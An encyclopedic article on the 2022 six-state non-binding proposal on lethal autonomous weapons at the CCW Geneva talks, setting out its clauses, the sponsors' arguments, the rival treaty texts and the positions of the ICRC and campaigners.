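# The 2022 six-state "Principles and Good Practices" proposal on lethal autonomous weapons

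## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons up to March 2022

Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed a set of *Principles and Good Practices* on lethal autonomous weapons at arms talks in Geneva in March 2022. The seven-page paper sets out non-binding principles for weapons that can find and attack targets without a person choosing each one. Many other states at the talks wanted a treaty on these weapons, and the two camps have disagreed over the legal form of any agreement ever since. The talks take place under a treaty from the early 1980s, and by custom its parties adopt a decision only if none of them objects.

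### Activating a weapon and choosing a target

A lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, describes the mechanism in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or a radio signal. The system compares the reading with a "target profile", a generalised description of a kind of target, and strikes if they match. The user therefore cannot know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, when or where. Such a weapon does not need artificial intelligence, and the ICRC's definition covers landmines, as a crude form of autonomous weapon.

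The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), is a more typical example. It is a loitering munition, a small unmanned aircraft that circles over an area and then dives onto its target. The manufacturer's brochure, *HARPY* (2025), calls it "fully autonomous" and lists its tasks after launch as searching for, identifying, acquiring and attacking enemy radars. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* contrasts it with the HARM, a homing missile that also attacks air defences, because a person directs the HARM, which then has only a short flight in which to find its target. Both weapons need a human decision, but the person launching a HARM decides to attack a particular radar, while the person launching a Harpy decides to attack whatever radar its seeker picks up in the area before the flight ends, and may never learn which one that was.

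The ICRC's definition excludes weapons that are autonomous only in other functions, such as a missile that steers itself or locks on to a target that a person has already chosen.

Most autonomous weapons now in use raise fewer difficulties than the definition might suggest. The ICRC reports that armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and nearly always with an operator who watches and can step in. It worries that armed forces are loosening those limits.

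States have never agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Tom Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a British parliamentary committee, says this is because each party prefers wording that suits its interests. British military doctrine, since withdrawn, reserved the term "fully autonomous" for machines able to understand higher-level intent. The Harpy cannot do this, so a ban using that definition would not cover it. Even the word "lethal" is disputed. Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, drops it because lethality depends on how a weapon is used, not on its design.

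### The law that already applies

Three rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, come up constantly in the Geneva debate. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only against military objectives, never against civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality prohibits attacks expected to cause incidental civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage expected. The rule of precautions in attack requires those who plan and carry out an attack to take all feasible steps to spare civilians.

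These duties fall on people, and autonomy changes when people must carry them out. A gunner firing at a radar can look at what is beside it, but someone launching a Harpy must make that judgement in advance for every radar it might find. According to the ICRC, users must ensure that every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time the weapon is active, allowing for foreseeable changes after activation. If the enemy parks a mobile radar next to a hospital an hour after launch, the proportionality calculation changes, but a seeker that responds to radar emissions cannot detect the hospital. The ICRC concludes that users can meet the requirement only under tight limits on targets, area and duration.

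A state that joins a legally binding instrument, such as a treaty, violates international law if it breaches its obligations under that instrument. A non-binding text records what states intend to do or regard as good conduct. Breaching it has political consequences at most, although any existing law that the text repeats remains binding. States made the same distinction in UN talks on cyber security. Digital Watch's *OEWG 2021 report* (2021) summarises their conclusion that voluntary norms add guidance on responsible behaviour but do not replace or alter legal obligations.

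### The Convention and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005 edition), usually shortened to Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons or CCW. It has 128 parties and aims to ban or regulate weapons that may cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects. It does this through protocols, which are separate agreements that each deal with one kind of weapon and bind only the states that accept them. Protocol II covers mines and booby-traps, and Protocol IV bans blinding lasers. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite Protocol IV because states agreed to it before such lasers were widely used.

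The parties take decisions by consensus, so a decision passes only if no party objects. The consensus requirement rests more on practice than on the written rules. The *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) set no voting threshold and refer decisions to an article of the treaty. But the previous review conference's *Final Document* (2001) records the president's statement that the parties had proceeded by consensus and that "no decisions have been taken by vote".

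Since 2017 the parties have left the subject of LAWS to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The group is "open-ended", which, as SIPRI explains, means that every party may take part. The parties set its task and meeting time in a decision called a mandate, and the group reports back to them. It cannot adopt a treaty. The mandate in force in March 2022, reproduced in the *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), required the group to work and adopt its report by consensus. A single objection can therefore block a proposal in the group, or later when the parties consider it.

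Decisions in the talks require consensus, so a single state can block one however large the majority in favor. Consensus also applies to procedure, so a state that wants no result can object to the agenda instead of arguing against a result.

### From the first meetings to the failure of 2021

The parties took up the subject in 2013 and held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to the timeline in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They set up the expert group at their Fifth Review Conference in 2016, and it first met in November 2017. Its 2018 report listed four possible outcomes: a binding instrument, a political declaration, further discussion of how existing law applies, and no new legal measures. The six-state proposal and the competing proposals of 2022 all developed from these options.

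In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. In outline:

- (a) IHL applies fully to all weapons systems, including LAWS.
- (b) Humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, since nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.
- (c) Interaction between humans and machines, at whatever stage of a weapon's life, should ensure that its use complies with international law.
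- (d) States must ensure accountability, among other things by operating the weapons within a responsible chain of human command.
- (e) A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use (a legal review).
- (f) States should consider physical security, hacking, proliferation and the risk that terrorists acquire the weapons.
- (g) Risk assessment and mitigation should be part of design, testing and deployment.
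- (h) States should consider how the technology could help in upholding IHL.
- (i) Policy measures should not anthropomorphise the technology.
- (j) Nor should they hamper its peaceful uses.
- (k) The CCW offers an appropriate framework for the issue.

Ten of these dated from 2018, and the group added only (c) in 2019. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, criticised them one by one in *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019). He argued that (a) settled nothing, because no state had ever denied that IHL applied, and that (e) restated an existing treaty duty. He thought (c) was useful, but as a placeholder, because it ties human involvement to legality without indicating how much involvement the law requires. He also noted that the introduction presents the principles as guidance for further work and not as its product. His criticism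 of the wording is fair. Still, (b) and (c) gave later drafters a common starting point, and Boulanin found that the papers of 2022, though they differed in other ways, agreed on compliance with IHL and on human responsibility.

The group's next task was to turn the principles into recommendations for the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. It met three times that year but failed to do so. The draft report went as far as proposing a new mandate to "negotiate an instrument", according to *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference*, an account by Stop Killer Robots, the coalition of non-governmental groups that campaigns for a treaty. On the last day, 8 December, the substance was removed from the report, and the Belgian chair, Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, could only issue the draft as a summary on his own responsibility.

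Accounts differ on who was to blame. Stop Killer Robots names the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Russia among a small group that blocked progress towards regulation. Boulanin attributes much of the failure to Russia and a handful of others, particularly India and Cuba, which opposed most of the draft. They may be describing different objections, since a state can resist a mandate to negotiate and still accept most of a report. Boulanin's account of who opposed the draft as a whole is probably more reliable because he has no campaign to advance, but it does not rule out that the United States and the United Kingdom opposed a negotiating mandate.

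The Sixth Review Conference met from 13 to 17 December and ended without binding controls, Klare (2022) reported in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*. It did renew the group's mandate for 2022, asking it to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", taking into account the example of existing CCW protocols "and other options". Supporters of a treaty could cite the reference to existing protocols, while opponents could cite "other options". Boulanin describes the text as mostly the old mandate with minor adjustments, negotiated in advance behind closed doors. Sixteen states issued a joint statement condemning abuse of the consensus practice, which he reads as aimed at Russia, although it did not name the country. Some of these states were among 23 that later expressed "deep disappointment" with the 2021 outcome in a joint working paper (2022).

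### The session of 7 to 11 March 2022

The group had ten days of meetings for the year, five in March and five in July. Ambassador Flávio Soares Damico of Brazil chaired the March session, which opened eleven days after Russia invaded Ukraine. Most delegations used the first day to condemn the invasion. Russia responded by calling for a postponement. It argued mainly that Western sanctions discriminated against its delegation, because experts could no longer fly directly from Moscow to Geneva.

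Ray Acheson of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom gives the fullest account of what followed in *We will not weaponise our way out of horror* (2022). Most delegations rejected the Russian complaint. Germany replied that travel was less convenient but not impossible, and that Russia had chosen to send nobody. Switzerland said that it had no travel restrictions to keep Russian officials out. The United Kingdom recalled that Covid rules had kept it and several others away from the review conference three months earlier without holding up the meeting. Russia had a real grievance about flights but a weak case for stopping everyone else's work. Because the group decided by consensus, Russia's continued objections still prevented it from adopting even its agenda until 25 July.

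After two days Damico moved the session into an informal format. The formal rules of procedure do not govern informal meetings, so delegations could at last discuss the papers, though they could not make decisions. The public could also no longer watch. The campaign asked for the live stream to continue and the chair agreed, but Russia blocked it, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Discussions at UN on Autonomous Weapon Systems Blocked by Russia*. Boulanin writes that Russia mostly kept silent for the remaining three days, speaking only to answer remarks about Ukraine.

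As a result, the evidence about the first debate on the six-state proposal is thin. Acheson acknowledges relying on second-hand accounts for events from the Wednesday onward, and Acheson's organisation and Stop Killer Robots were campaigning for a treaty. The official United Nations report gives those three days one sentence and does not explain why they were informal. The campaigners and Boulanin agree about the obstruction, and the dates in the official report are consistent with their accounts. Reports of who said what about the proposals deserve more caution.

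Delegations were considering three papers. The United Kingdom proposed a document of guidelines and best practices (2022) on applying international humanitarian law to autonomous weapons. Ten delegations, including Argentina, the Philippines and the State of Palestine, proposed a roadmap (2022) towards a new, binding protocol. The third paper, the six-state proposal, set out voluntary principles and good practices.

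Acheson and Boulanin both call this last paper "US-led", and Stop Killer Robots also describes the United States as leading it, but the paper lists its six sponsors alphabetically and gives none a special role. Five of the six, all but South Korea, had already made a joint contribution to the 2021 talks, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA).

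## What the six states proposed and why

The United Nations reissued the six-state proposal on 8 August 2022 as working paper CCW/GGE.1/2022/WP.2, which has 36 numbered paragraphs. The March version numbered its paragraphs differently, and delegates used the March numbers in the spring debates. Their references to paragraphs 11, 20 and 29 correspond to paragraphs 17, 26 and 35 of the August text.

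The sponsors deliberately reused much existing wording. In *Statement delivered by Ambassador Ichiro Ogasawara of Japan*, Ogasawara (2022) told the expert group that the sponsors had restructured documents the parties had already adopted. After most of the clauses they took over, the sponsors named the source in brackets: the group's 2018 and 2019 reports, the eleven guiding principles, or the 2021 declaration of the Sixth Review Conference. A clause without a note may be new to the talks or may repeat general international law.

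### Scope, prohibitions and design rules

The proposal does not define an autonomous weapon. Paragraph 11 offers a looser test, without citing a source. It says the principles "may be of particular relevance" where an operator relies on autonomous functions to select and engage targets with lethal force and has not identified a specific target before activating the weapon. Launching a Harpy loitering munition meets this test, but firing a HARM anti-radiation missile does not. The test concerns how a person uses a weapon, so the same weapon could meet it in one use and fail it in another. Because the test is only a guide to relevance, failing it does not entirely exclude a weapon from the proposal.

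Paragraph 12 adds four considerations from the 2018 report: definitions should not prejudge policy choices; technical features alone may not be enough to characterise these weapons; a general threshold of autonomy would be hard to set because autonomy is a matter of degree; and questions of accountability require attention to the human role.

Under paragraph 16, states must never use weapons that are of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or otherwise cannot be used in accordance with IHL. The sponsors copied this from the 2021 declaration. According to Ogasawara, this was the first time the parties had agreed on criteria under which a weapon in this area "must not be used".

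Paragraph 17 goes further, because it applies these limits to people who design weapons. It has four rules and no source note:

- (a) Designers must not create a weapon for attacks on the civilian population, including attacks meant to terrorise it.
- (b) They must not design a weapon to cause incidental civilian harm that would invariably be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage.
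- (c) They must not design autonomous functions for attacks that would fall outside the responsibility of the human command using the weapon.
- (d) They must develop weapons so that commanders can anticipate and control the effects of attacks, as far as distinction and proportionality require in the circumstances, and so that the human command remains responsible for attacks that rely on autonomous functions.

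Rules (a) and (b) could apply to any weapon. Rule (b) is hard to breach, because a weapon that caused excessive harm in most attacks, but not all, would not violate it. Rules (c) and (d) deal with autonomy. Rule (d) is the most demanding clause in the proposal, but it does not specify how predictable a weapon's effects must be.

This paragraph drew the closest questioning. *Autonomous weapons and questions of ethics, control, and accountability* (Acheson and Pytlak, 2022) describes an online meeting about it in June 2022. Switzerland asked why the paragraph concentrated on design, when weapons often become indiscriminate through the way soldiers use them in the confusion of war. The United States replied that anyone can misuse any weapon, and that the paragraph dealt with weapons unlawful by their nature. New Zealand then asked whether the text could therefore prohibit such weapons outright,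 not just their use. Ireland asked why rules (c) and (d) could not become general prohibitions in a treaty.

New Zealand also raised accidents, in which a weapon kills civilians although nobody designed it to harm them. The United States replied that such deaths are sometimes tragic and unavoidable and do not necessarily violate IHL. It added that the customary standard of care may be unclear for new technology, so states need doctrine, procedures and training. The reply is correct that the law does not treat every civilian death as a breach, but it leaves Switzerland's concern to the proposal's later paragraphs on use, which are less specific.

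Not all the sponsors seemed comfortable with design limits. Acheson (2022), in *Intersessional meeting on autonomous weapons highlights two paths forward*, reports that at an online meeting on 26 and 27 April, the United Kingdom questioned whether states could constrain what a weapon system can do. New Zealand pointed out that rule (d), in a paper the United Kingdom had co-sponsored, already did something similar.

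### Use, responsibility and good practices

Paragraphs 18 to 21 concern weapons that are lawful in themselves. Operators and commanders must apply IHL through a responsible chain of command, and human beings must make certain judgements in good faith, based on the information they have at the time. Both points come from the 2019 report. The paragraphs on distinction, proportionality and precautions have no source note, but they restate the general rules with a reference to autonomous weapons added. They do not explain how an operator should judge proportionality for a target that the weapon will find an hour after launch.

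Paragraphs 22 to 24 cover responsibility. The sponsors repeat from earlier texts that accountability cannot pass to machines and that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals. Paragraph 24 sets out the ordinary law of state responsibility, without a source note. A state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits with an autonomous weapon, and the conduct of its armed forces counts as its own. A government therefore could not escape responsibility by blaming the software. In June the United States added that autonomy might help investigators, since a weapon can log its operations. But South Korea, another sponsor, warned against an "excessive extension" of international law and argued that countries apply accountability differently.

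Paragraph 25 repeats the guiding principle on human-machine interaction, and paragraph 26 lists twelve good practices that can put it into effect.

| Good practice in paragraph 26 | Source that the sponsors note |
|---|---|
| (a) Legal reviews | 2019 report |
| (b) Rigorous testing and evaluation | 2019 report |
| (c) Physical and cyber security | Guiding principle (f) |
| (d) Readily understandable interfaces and controls | 2019 report |
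| (e) Policies, doctrine and procedures | 2019 report |
| (f) Training of personnel | 2019 report |
| (g) A domestic legal framework for holding personnel accountable | None |
| (h) Rules of engagement that limit use | 2019 report |
| (i) Operations under a responsible command | None |
| (j) Reporting of incidents that may involve violations | None |
| (k) Assessment or investigation of such incidents | None |
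| (l) Measures against unintended engagements | None |

Guiding principle (d) already covers responsible command, so that part of the proposal was not new. The more useful additions are items (g), (j) and (k), which concern what a state does after something has gone wrong. The proposal also adds some detail to the items it inherited. For example, testing should show that a system works as anticipated in realistic operational conditions.

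Paragraphs 27 to 29 restate earlier texts on legal reviews. States remain free to choose their own review method, and any exchange of experience is voluntary. Paragraph 30 adds four practices. Reviewers consider whether the weapon falls under the prohibition in paragraph 16, and then whether a CCW protocol or another specific rule applies to it. They work from an appropriate understanding of the weapon's capabilities, limitations, planned uses and expected effects. They also advise on practical measures that would help users comply with the law.

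In April, Austria asked whether a weapon would need another review if it began to behave differently after the first. Paragraph 29 calls for a review of modifications that significantly change the use of an existing weapon. If a system's targeting software continues to learn, its behaviour might change while its use stays the same, so the paragraph does not clearly answer Austria's question. Argentina was concerned that countries that import weapons have less capacity to evaluate them than countries that make them, and it expected autonomy to widen the gap.

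After further inherited clauses on risk assessment, paragraph 35, which has no source note, lists ways to reduce unintended engagements, such as strikes on civilians or on the wrong military target. States can limit the types of target a system may engage, and how long, how widely and on what scale it operates, for instance by building in a mechanism that destroys or deactivates it. They can reduce unintended bias in the artificial intelligence, as well as automation bias, the tendency of operators to trust a machine too readily. They can also improve control over the timing and precision of force.

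The six states and the ICRC largely agree on which controls matter. The proposal includes the same limits on targets, area and duration that the ICRC regards as necessary for lawful use, but it presents them as optional.

### What the verbs commit states to

The proposal is not binding, but it uses the word "must" throughout. In paragraphs 16 and 18 to 21, the word mostly describes duties that states already have. For example, attacking civilians with an autonomous weapon would be illegal even without the proposal. The design rules in paragraph 17 have less basis in existing law, since IHL chiefly regulates how parties to a conflict use weapons. In that paragraph, "must" expresses, at least in part, a political standard.

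The proposal uses "should" for recommendations, as in the guiding principles, and "can" for options. Legal reviews "can include" the practices in paragraph 30, for example, so a state could adopt none of them without contradicting the text. "Shall", the usual verb for treaty obligations, appears only once, in paragraph 15, where the sponsors repeat an old formula that protects civilians and combatants in cases no treaty covers.

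Under paragraph 36, on implementation, the parties would "intend to" apply the principles in their national systems "as appropriate", share policies and experience voluntarily, and keep the text under review. They would develop it further by consensus while continuing to consider "other possible measures", which could include a later treaty. The paragraph sets no deadline, requires no reporting and assigns no body to check implementation.

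### The sponsors' case

The sponsors' legal argument is older than the proposal. The United States' *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) called the law of war a "robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons. In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the United States argued that IHL does not forbid a weapon to select and engage a target, and that armed forces have used such weapons, including the Aegis and Patriot air defence systems, for decades without legal controversy. It also argued that the law imposes duties on the people who use a weapon and does not require the weapon itself to make legal judgements. On this view, states already have rules but need to work out how they apply, which is the purpose of the good practices.

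The precedents are good evidence that autonomous targeting is not unlawful in itself, but weaker evidence about weapons that target people. In June 2022 the United States argued that nobody considers existing weapons with autonomous targeting unethical, and the ICRC replied that detecting and striking missiles differs from selecting and striking human beings. The United States accepted that new technology might one day require new law, but was not yet persuaded that it did.

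The sponsors also argue that autonomy can spare civilians. South Korea told the April meeting that autonomous weapons could reduce human error and improve targeting, and Japan agreed that in some cases they might lessen civilian harm. In its 2024 submission, the United States cited the Phalanx, a ship's gun that hits incoming projectiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could. It warned that new bans could hold back "smart" weapons and so favour "dumb" ones that put civilians at greater risk.

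The same submission distinguishes human judgement from human control. An operator who reflexively approves every strike a computer recommends controls the weapon but exercises little judgement. Automating basic tasks may give the operator time to think about the wider situation. This is a serious objection to any rule that merely requires a person to press the button. The claim about civilian harm has less support, because success against missiles does not show that a machine can tell a combatant from a civilian. Even air defence has gone wrong. Breaking Defense's *'Not the right time'* reports that one such system killed friendly aircrew in 2003.

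The United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) proposed that the group identify characteristics of the weapons instead of negotiating a definition. It compared the sophistication of a weapon's software to the fuel in a rocket, arguing that the law governs how people use the rocket, regardless of whether the fuel is solid or liquid. It also argued that a technical definition might become obsolete as the technology advanced.

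Although the United States had resisted negotiating a definition, the State Department told Breaking Defense in March 2023 that it was "not the right time" to negotiate a treaty, partly because states still disagreed about which weapons they were discussing. In its 2024 submission, the United States maintained that IHL applies with or without a definition, but conceded that disagreement about the nature of the weapons had led to divergent views about the outcome.

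The remaining argument in 2022 was practical. Ogasawara presented the proposal as a way to secure what eight years of talks had produced and urged the group to proceed "one step at a time". He added that the text would be a useful reference if treaty negotiations ever began. Australia called it a "realistic deliverable" for that year. The United States claimed that no other proposal was as "progressive", because the others were about future work. In its 2023 reply, the State Department advised states that wanted a treaty to support the six-state text "even if they only do so as an intermediate step". It warned that negotiations were likely to fail while states disagreed on fundamentals.

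By November 2026 the American position had hardened. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) summarises a working paper dated 4 November, CCW/CONF.VII/WP.2, that the United States submitted to the Seventh Review Conference. The United States asked for the expert group to have five more years to develop a non-binding instrument, which would have extended its work to 2031, fourteen years after it first met. The United States argued that nobody had yet shown that these weapons are indiscriminate by nature or cause excessive injury, or that new bans are needed. It also argued that military practice showed that appropriate use of autonomy can reduce the risk to civilians, and that to "hamper responsible innovation" would run against the CCW's humanitarian purpose.

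The paper also defended the non-binding form on its merits. It argued that states could adopt and update such rules more quickly as technology and military practice changed, and would avoid having separate legal regimes for countries that had ratified a treaty and countries that had not. Both points have some force, since ratification is slow and a treaty binds only those who join. But the 2022 text provides for changes by consensus, so a single objection could block an update. It also lets each state implement the principles "as appropriate", which could lead to different rules in different countries.

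In 2023 the State Department presented the non-binding text to treaty supporters as a possible step towards a treaty. In its 2026 paper, the United States treats a non-binding instrument as the goal and considers a treaty unnecessary. This gave supporters who had doubted the 2023 offer more reason to doubt it, although the paper does not commit the other five sponsors.

### How other delegations responded in 2022

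France was the most prominent supporter outside the six. It and Germany favoured a two-tier approach that would ban "fully" autonomous weapons and regulate "partially" autonomous ones, but France said at the April meeting that the group could adopt a code of conduct that year, which would lead states to regulate the weapons nationally. In June it praised the good practices in paragraph 26 and endorsed human-machine interaction as the main theme of any outcome. India found parts of the proposal useful.

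Others objected to the order of work. Ireland was willing to help write codes of conduct, but only after states had settled a framework of prohibitions and regulations. Austria agreed that the group had to deliver something after so many years, but said it should not accept just any outcome. The Philippines said the six states' vision did not have consensus and suggested that the chair "marry" the proposal to the rival roadmap, with a binding instrument as the stated goal.

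Panama and the State of Palestine objected to the idea of "good practices" itself. Palestine argued that nobody can describe good practice for a weapon before it exists, that the practices would reflect the experience of heavily armed states more than that of victims, and that the phrase implies the weapons have benefits. Panama likewise asked what the practices would be based on if the states developing these weapons maintained that the weapons did not yet exist.

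The answer depends on how autonomous weapons are defined, which the sponsors had left open. If Aegis and Patriot count, as the United States holds, armed forces have decades of practice to draw on. If the term covers only more advanced systems that nobody has fielded, Panama's objection is strong. The claim that the weapons have benefits was contested, but a rule on testing or incident reporting does not depend on it.

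In June the United States, the United Kingdom and Switzerland suggested working on substance first and leaving the question of legal form aside. Mexico replied that the two are not strictly separable. Switzerland also described a possible way to combine the approaches, in which a binding protocol would prohibit weapons whose effects users cannot control and an annex would contain practical measures like those the six states had listed. The Philippines and Uruguay agreed that good practices and a treaty were compatible.

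## The case for a binding treaty and where the two sides part

Treaty supporters brought their own texts to the 2022 talks. Some clauses in those texts match the six-state proposal almost word for word, so the two sides agreed on more than one would expect from their argument over legal form.

### The rival texts

Ten delegations submitted the *Roadmap Towards a New Protocol on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). They wanted the expert group to record the points delegations already agreed on, develop them in its report, then recommend that the parties start negotiating a legally binding instrument. Their outline calls for "meaningful human control", meaning that a person exercises judgement about using the weapon and an operator can supervise it and call off an attack. The outline shares most of the six states' design rules, but omits the one requiring that commanders be able to anticipate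 and control a weapon's effects.

On 11 March 2022 Switzerland read out a joint submission by 23 states, which became a working paper of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2022). Switzerland (2022) described the submission's points as "sign posts" for assessing all proposals and said that the submission excluded none of them. Under it, states would work to prohibit autonomous weapons that are not predictable or controllable enough to meet legal requirements, and would agree limits on the others, for example on targets, duration, area and scale. Voluntary measures could complement international rules but not replace them. Boulanin counts the paper among those that expressly call for a binding instrument, but it calls only for "rules and limits". This looser wording may help explain why the paper had more than twice as many sponsors as the roadmap.

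Most of the roadmap's sponsors then helped to write a treaty. Anand and Puscas (2023), in *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies*, list eight sponsors for the July version of *Draft Protocol VI* (2022), and the August version lists eleven. Its main provisions are:

- States may not develop, produce, possess, acquire, deploy, transfer or use an autonomous weapon if its functions are designed for attacks outside meaningful human control and its use does not comply with IHL or "the dictates of public conscience".
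- States must keep meaningful human control over every weapon with autonomous functions throughout its life.
- Weapons may not rely on data sets that can perpetuate social biases.
- States must review a weapon again if its effects or use change, including through self-learning.
- States must report every year on their compliance and prevent and suppress violations under their jurisdiction.

The rule on self-learning answers the question Austria asked the six sponsors in April. Evan Garcia, the Philippine ambassador in Geneva, gave an ethical reason for the draft in a statement published by his mission. He said algorithms should not take over life-or-death decisions or reduce people to data.

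In another paper to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2022), seven European states, including France and Germany, proposed outlawing lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulating the rest. They did not specify what legal form these rules should take. Acheson (2022) reports in *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons* that Russia saw no need for any new rules.

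### The Red Cross and the campaigners

The ICRC wanted binding rules that went further than any of these texts. In *Autonomous weapons* (2022), a statement issued after the July session, it called for bans on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and on those designed or used to apply force against people. It also called for legal limits on the design and use of all other autonomous weapons, to preserve human judgement and control over specific attacks.

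Stop Killer Robots likewise wanted to ban weapons that nobody can meaningfully control and weapons that target people. *Building a foundation to protect humanity* (Varella and Pytlak, 2022) summarises its reasons, which include algorithmic bias, gaps in accountability, arms races and a lower threshold for using force. The campaign feared that voluntary practices would let armed forces develop and use the weapons before states set any limits, according to its *Growing Consensus on Policy at UN Discussions on AWS* (2022).

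The six-state proposal acknowledges that unintended bias in artificial intelligence could contribute to attacks on civilians. In *Interventions by Article 36 at the UN CCW GGE* (2022), Richard Moyes of Article 36 asked how a state could lawfully field a system with such bias, and how this fits with the legal concept of doubt about whether a person is a civilian. The sponsors could reply that they listed bias as something to reduce, but their text does not say how much remaining bias would make a weapon unlawful.

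None of the three pro-treaty texts contains a general ban on targeting people, although Argentina and the State of Palestine favoured one. The campaign's *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument, but criticises states for still not addressing weapons that target people. Support for a treaty is therefore much broader than support for this ban.

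### One drone under three sets of rules

Suppose a commander launches a drone to attack any person who matches a stored sensor profile, such as a human shape carrying a rifle-shaped object. The drone may attack anywhere in a set area for six hours, and nobody watches it after launch.

The six-state proposal, as the United Nations reissued it, does not forbid this launch in principle. The proposal covers the drone because the operator has not identified a particular target before activation. The commander would have to expect the drone to attack only lawful targets, to cause no excessive civilian harm, and to have effects that its users can anticipate and control as far as the law requires. The launch might be lawful on a stretch of front line that civilians have left, but almost certainly not in a farming district where people carry tools and hunting rifles. The proposal mentions limits on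 area and duration as options, and this commander has adopted both. It does not expressly require anyone to watch the drone or be able to recall it.

Under the draft protocol, letting the drone fly unwatched would breach the duty to keep meaningful human control. An operator would have to be able to supervise it and abort its attacks, which would be difficult if the enemy jammed the radio link.

It is less clear whether the drone itself would be illegal. The draft joins its two conditions for a ban with "and", so a weapon outside human control would be banned only if it also failed the test of IHL or public conscience. This drone probably would fail, because the draft prohibits systems that cannot recognise fighters who are out of action, and a profile based on a rifle shape does not identify a wounded soldier. A drone with better sensors and an attentive operator might pass. The draft sets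 no specific limit on area or duration, so the drone could operate for six days instead of six hours if the operator kept control.

The roadmap is stricter on one point. In a garbled clause that closely follows the six states' test of relevance, it places any weapon that meets the test outside meaningful human control "by definition". Read literally, the clause would cover the Harpy. The draft protocol omits this clause.

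The ICRC would forbid the drone because it targets people, even with better sensors, an attentive operator or a battlefield without civilians. If its target profile described tanks instead, the ICRC would allow the weapon, provided that users could predict its effects and the law limited its use.

| Question | Six-state proposal | Draft Protocol VI | ICRC position |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the drone target people by profile? | Yes, if the attack complies with IHL | Yes, if it complies with IHL and public conscience and stays under meaningful human control | No |
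| Must an operator be able to stop it? | No express duty | Yes | Does not arise, because the drone is banned |
| Are limits on area and time compulsory? | No, they are options | No specific limits | Does not arise here; for other weapons, binding limits on use |
| Would the rules bind states? | Only where they repeat existing law | Yes, for states that join | Yes, in the treaty it wants |

### Whether existing law is enough

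The United Kingdom told the July session that existing IHL is suitable for regulating new weapons capabilities, and that states needed a manual on applying it. It had warned in June that too much regulation, or a binding treaty, could prevent artificial intelligence from helping armed forces to follow the law. Austria disputed that autonomy would make attacks more precise, arguing that a weapon attacking by generalised profile applies one decision to many different situations.

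The ICRC replied to the legal argument by pointing out that states created the CCW because general principles had not always prevented severe harm from particular weapons. This precedent refutes the idea that special rules are pointless wherever general law applies, but it does not prove that autonomous weapons need them.

Treaty supporters weakened their own case by saying that weapons unable to comply with IHL are already prohibited in practice. If so, a treaty banning only those weapons would add little. In July, Ireland warned against a text that merely declared unlawful weapons unlawful, according to Iwamoto's *Trends in Discussion on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS) Regulations* (2023).

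The United States had a similar difficulty. It told the same session that parts of the six-state proposal were not voluntary, because the paragraphs on prohibited weapons and on design already reflected binding norms. If the design rules are already law, the sponsors should lose little by repeating them in a treaty; otherwise, existing law has a gap that the sponsors themselves thought worth filling.

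In practice, the two sides differ over supervision. Canada said that keeping human control throughout a weapon's life does not always mean controlling it in real time. Chile and Mexico wanted rules that allowed constant human supervision. Each state reviews its own weapons, so two governments could apply the same law to the drone and reach opposite conclusions. Austria argued that without greater legal clarity, the standard for these reviews would start low or gradually fall. This is a good argument for more detailed rules but a weaker one for a treaty, since an agreed manual could also provide detail, though it could not oblige governments to follow it.

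Clarifying IHL would not produce the ban the ICRC wants on autonomous weapons that target people, because IHL allows attacks on enemy combatants and has no specific rule against selecting them by sensor profile. South Korea believed that better compliance with IHL would meet the ethical concerns. The Philippines replied that the principle against machines replacing humans in decisions to use force was more fundamental than a legal rule. On this view, existing law is insufficient even where its meaning is clear.

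### Whether voluntary rules work, and how fast

Switzerland said in July that voluntary measures could supplement binding rules but not replace them. The United States replied that IHL had often developed through non-binding texts, and cited the 2008 Montreux Document on private military and security companies. The United Kingdom also cited the San Remo Manual on naval warfare and the Tallinn Manual on cyber operations. These precedents show that governments and lawyers can agree on detailed guidance without a treaty, but not that the guidance changed anyone's conduct.

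In February 2023, the United States launched its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The declaration covers military AI in general, not only weapons. Its measures include legal reviews, testing, training, senior oversight of high-consequence uses and the ability to deactivate systems that behave unexpectedly. By the end of 2024, more than 50 states had endorsed it, including all six sponsors of the 2022 proposal, but not Russia, China or India.

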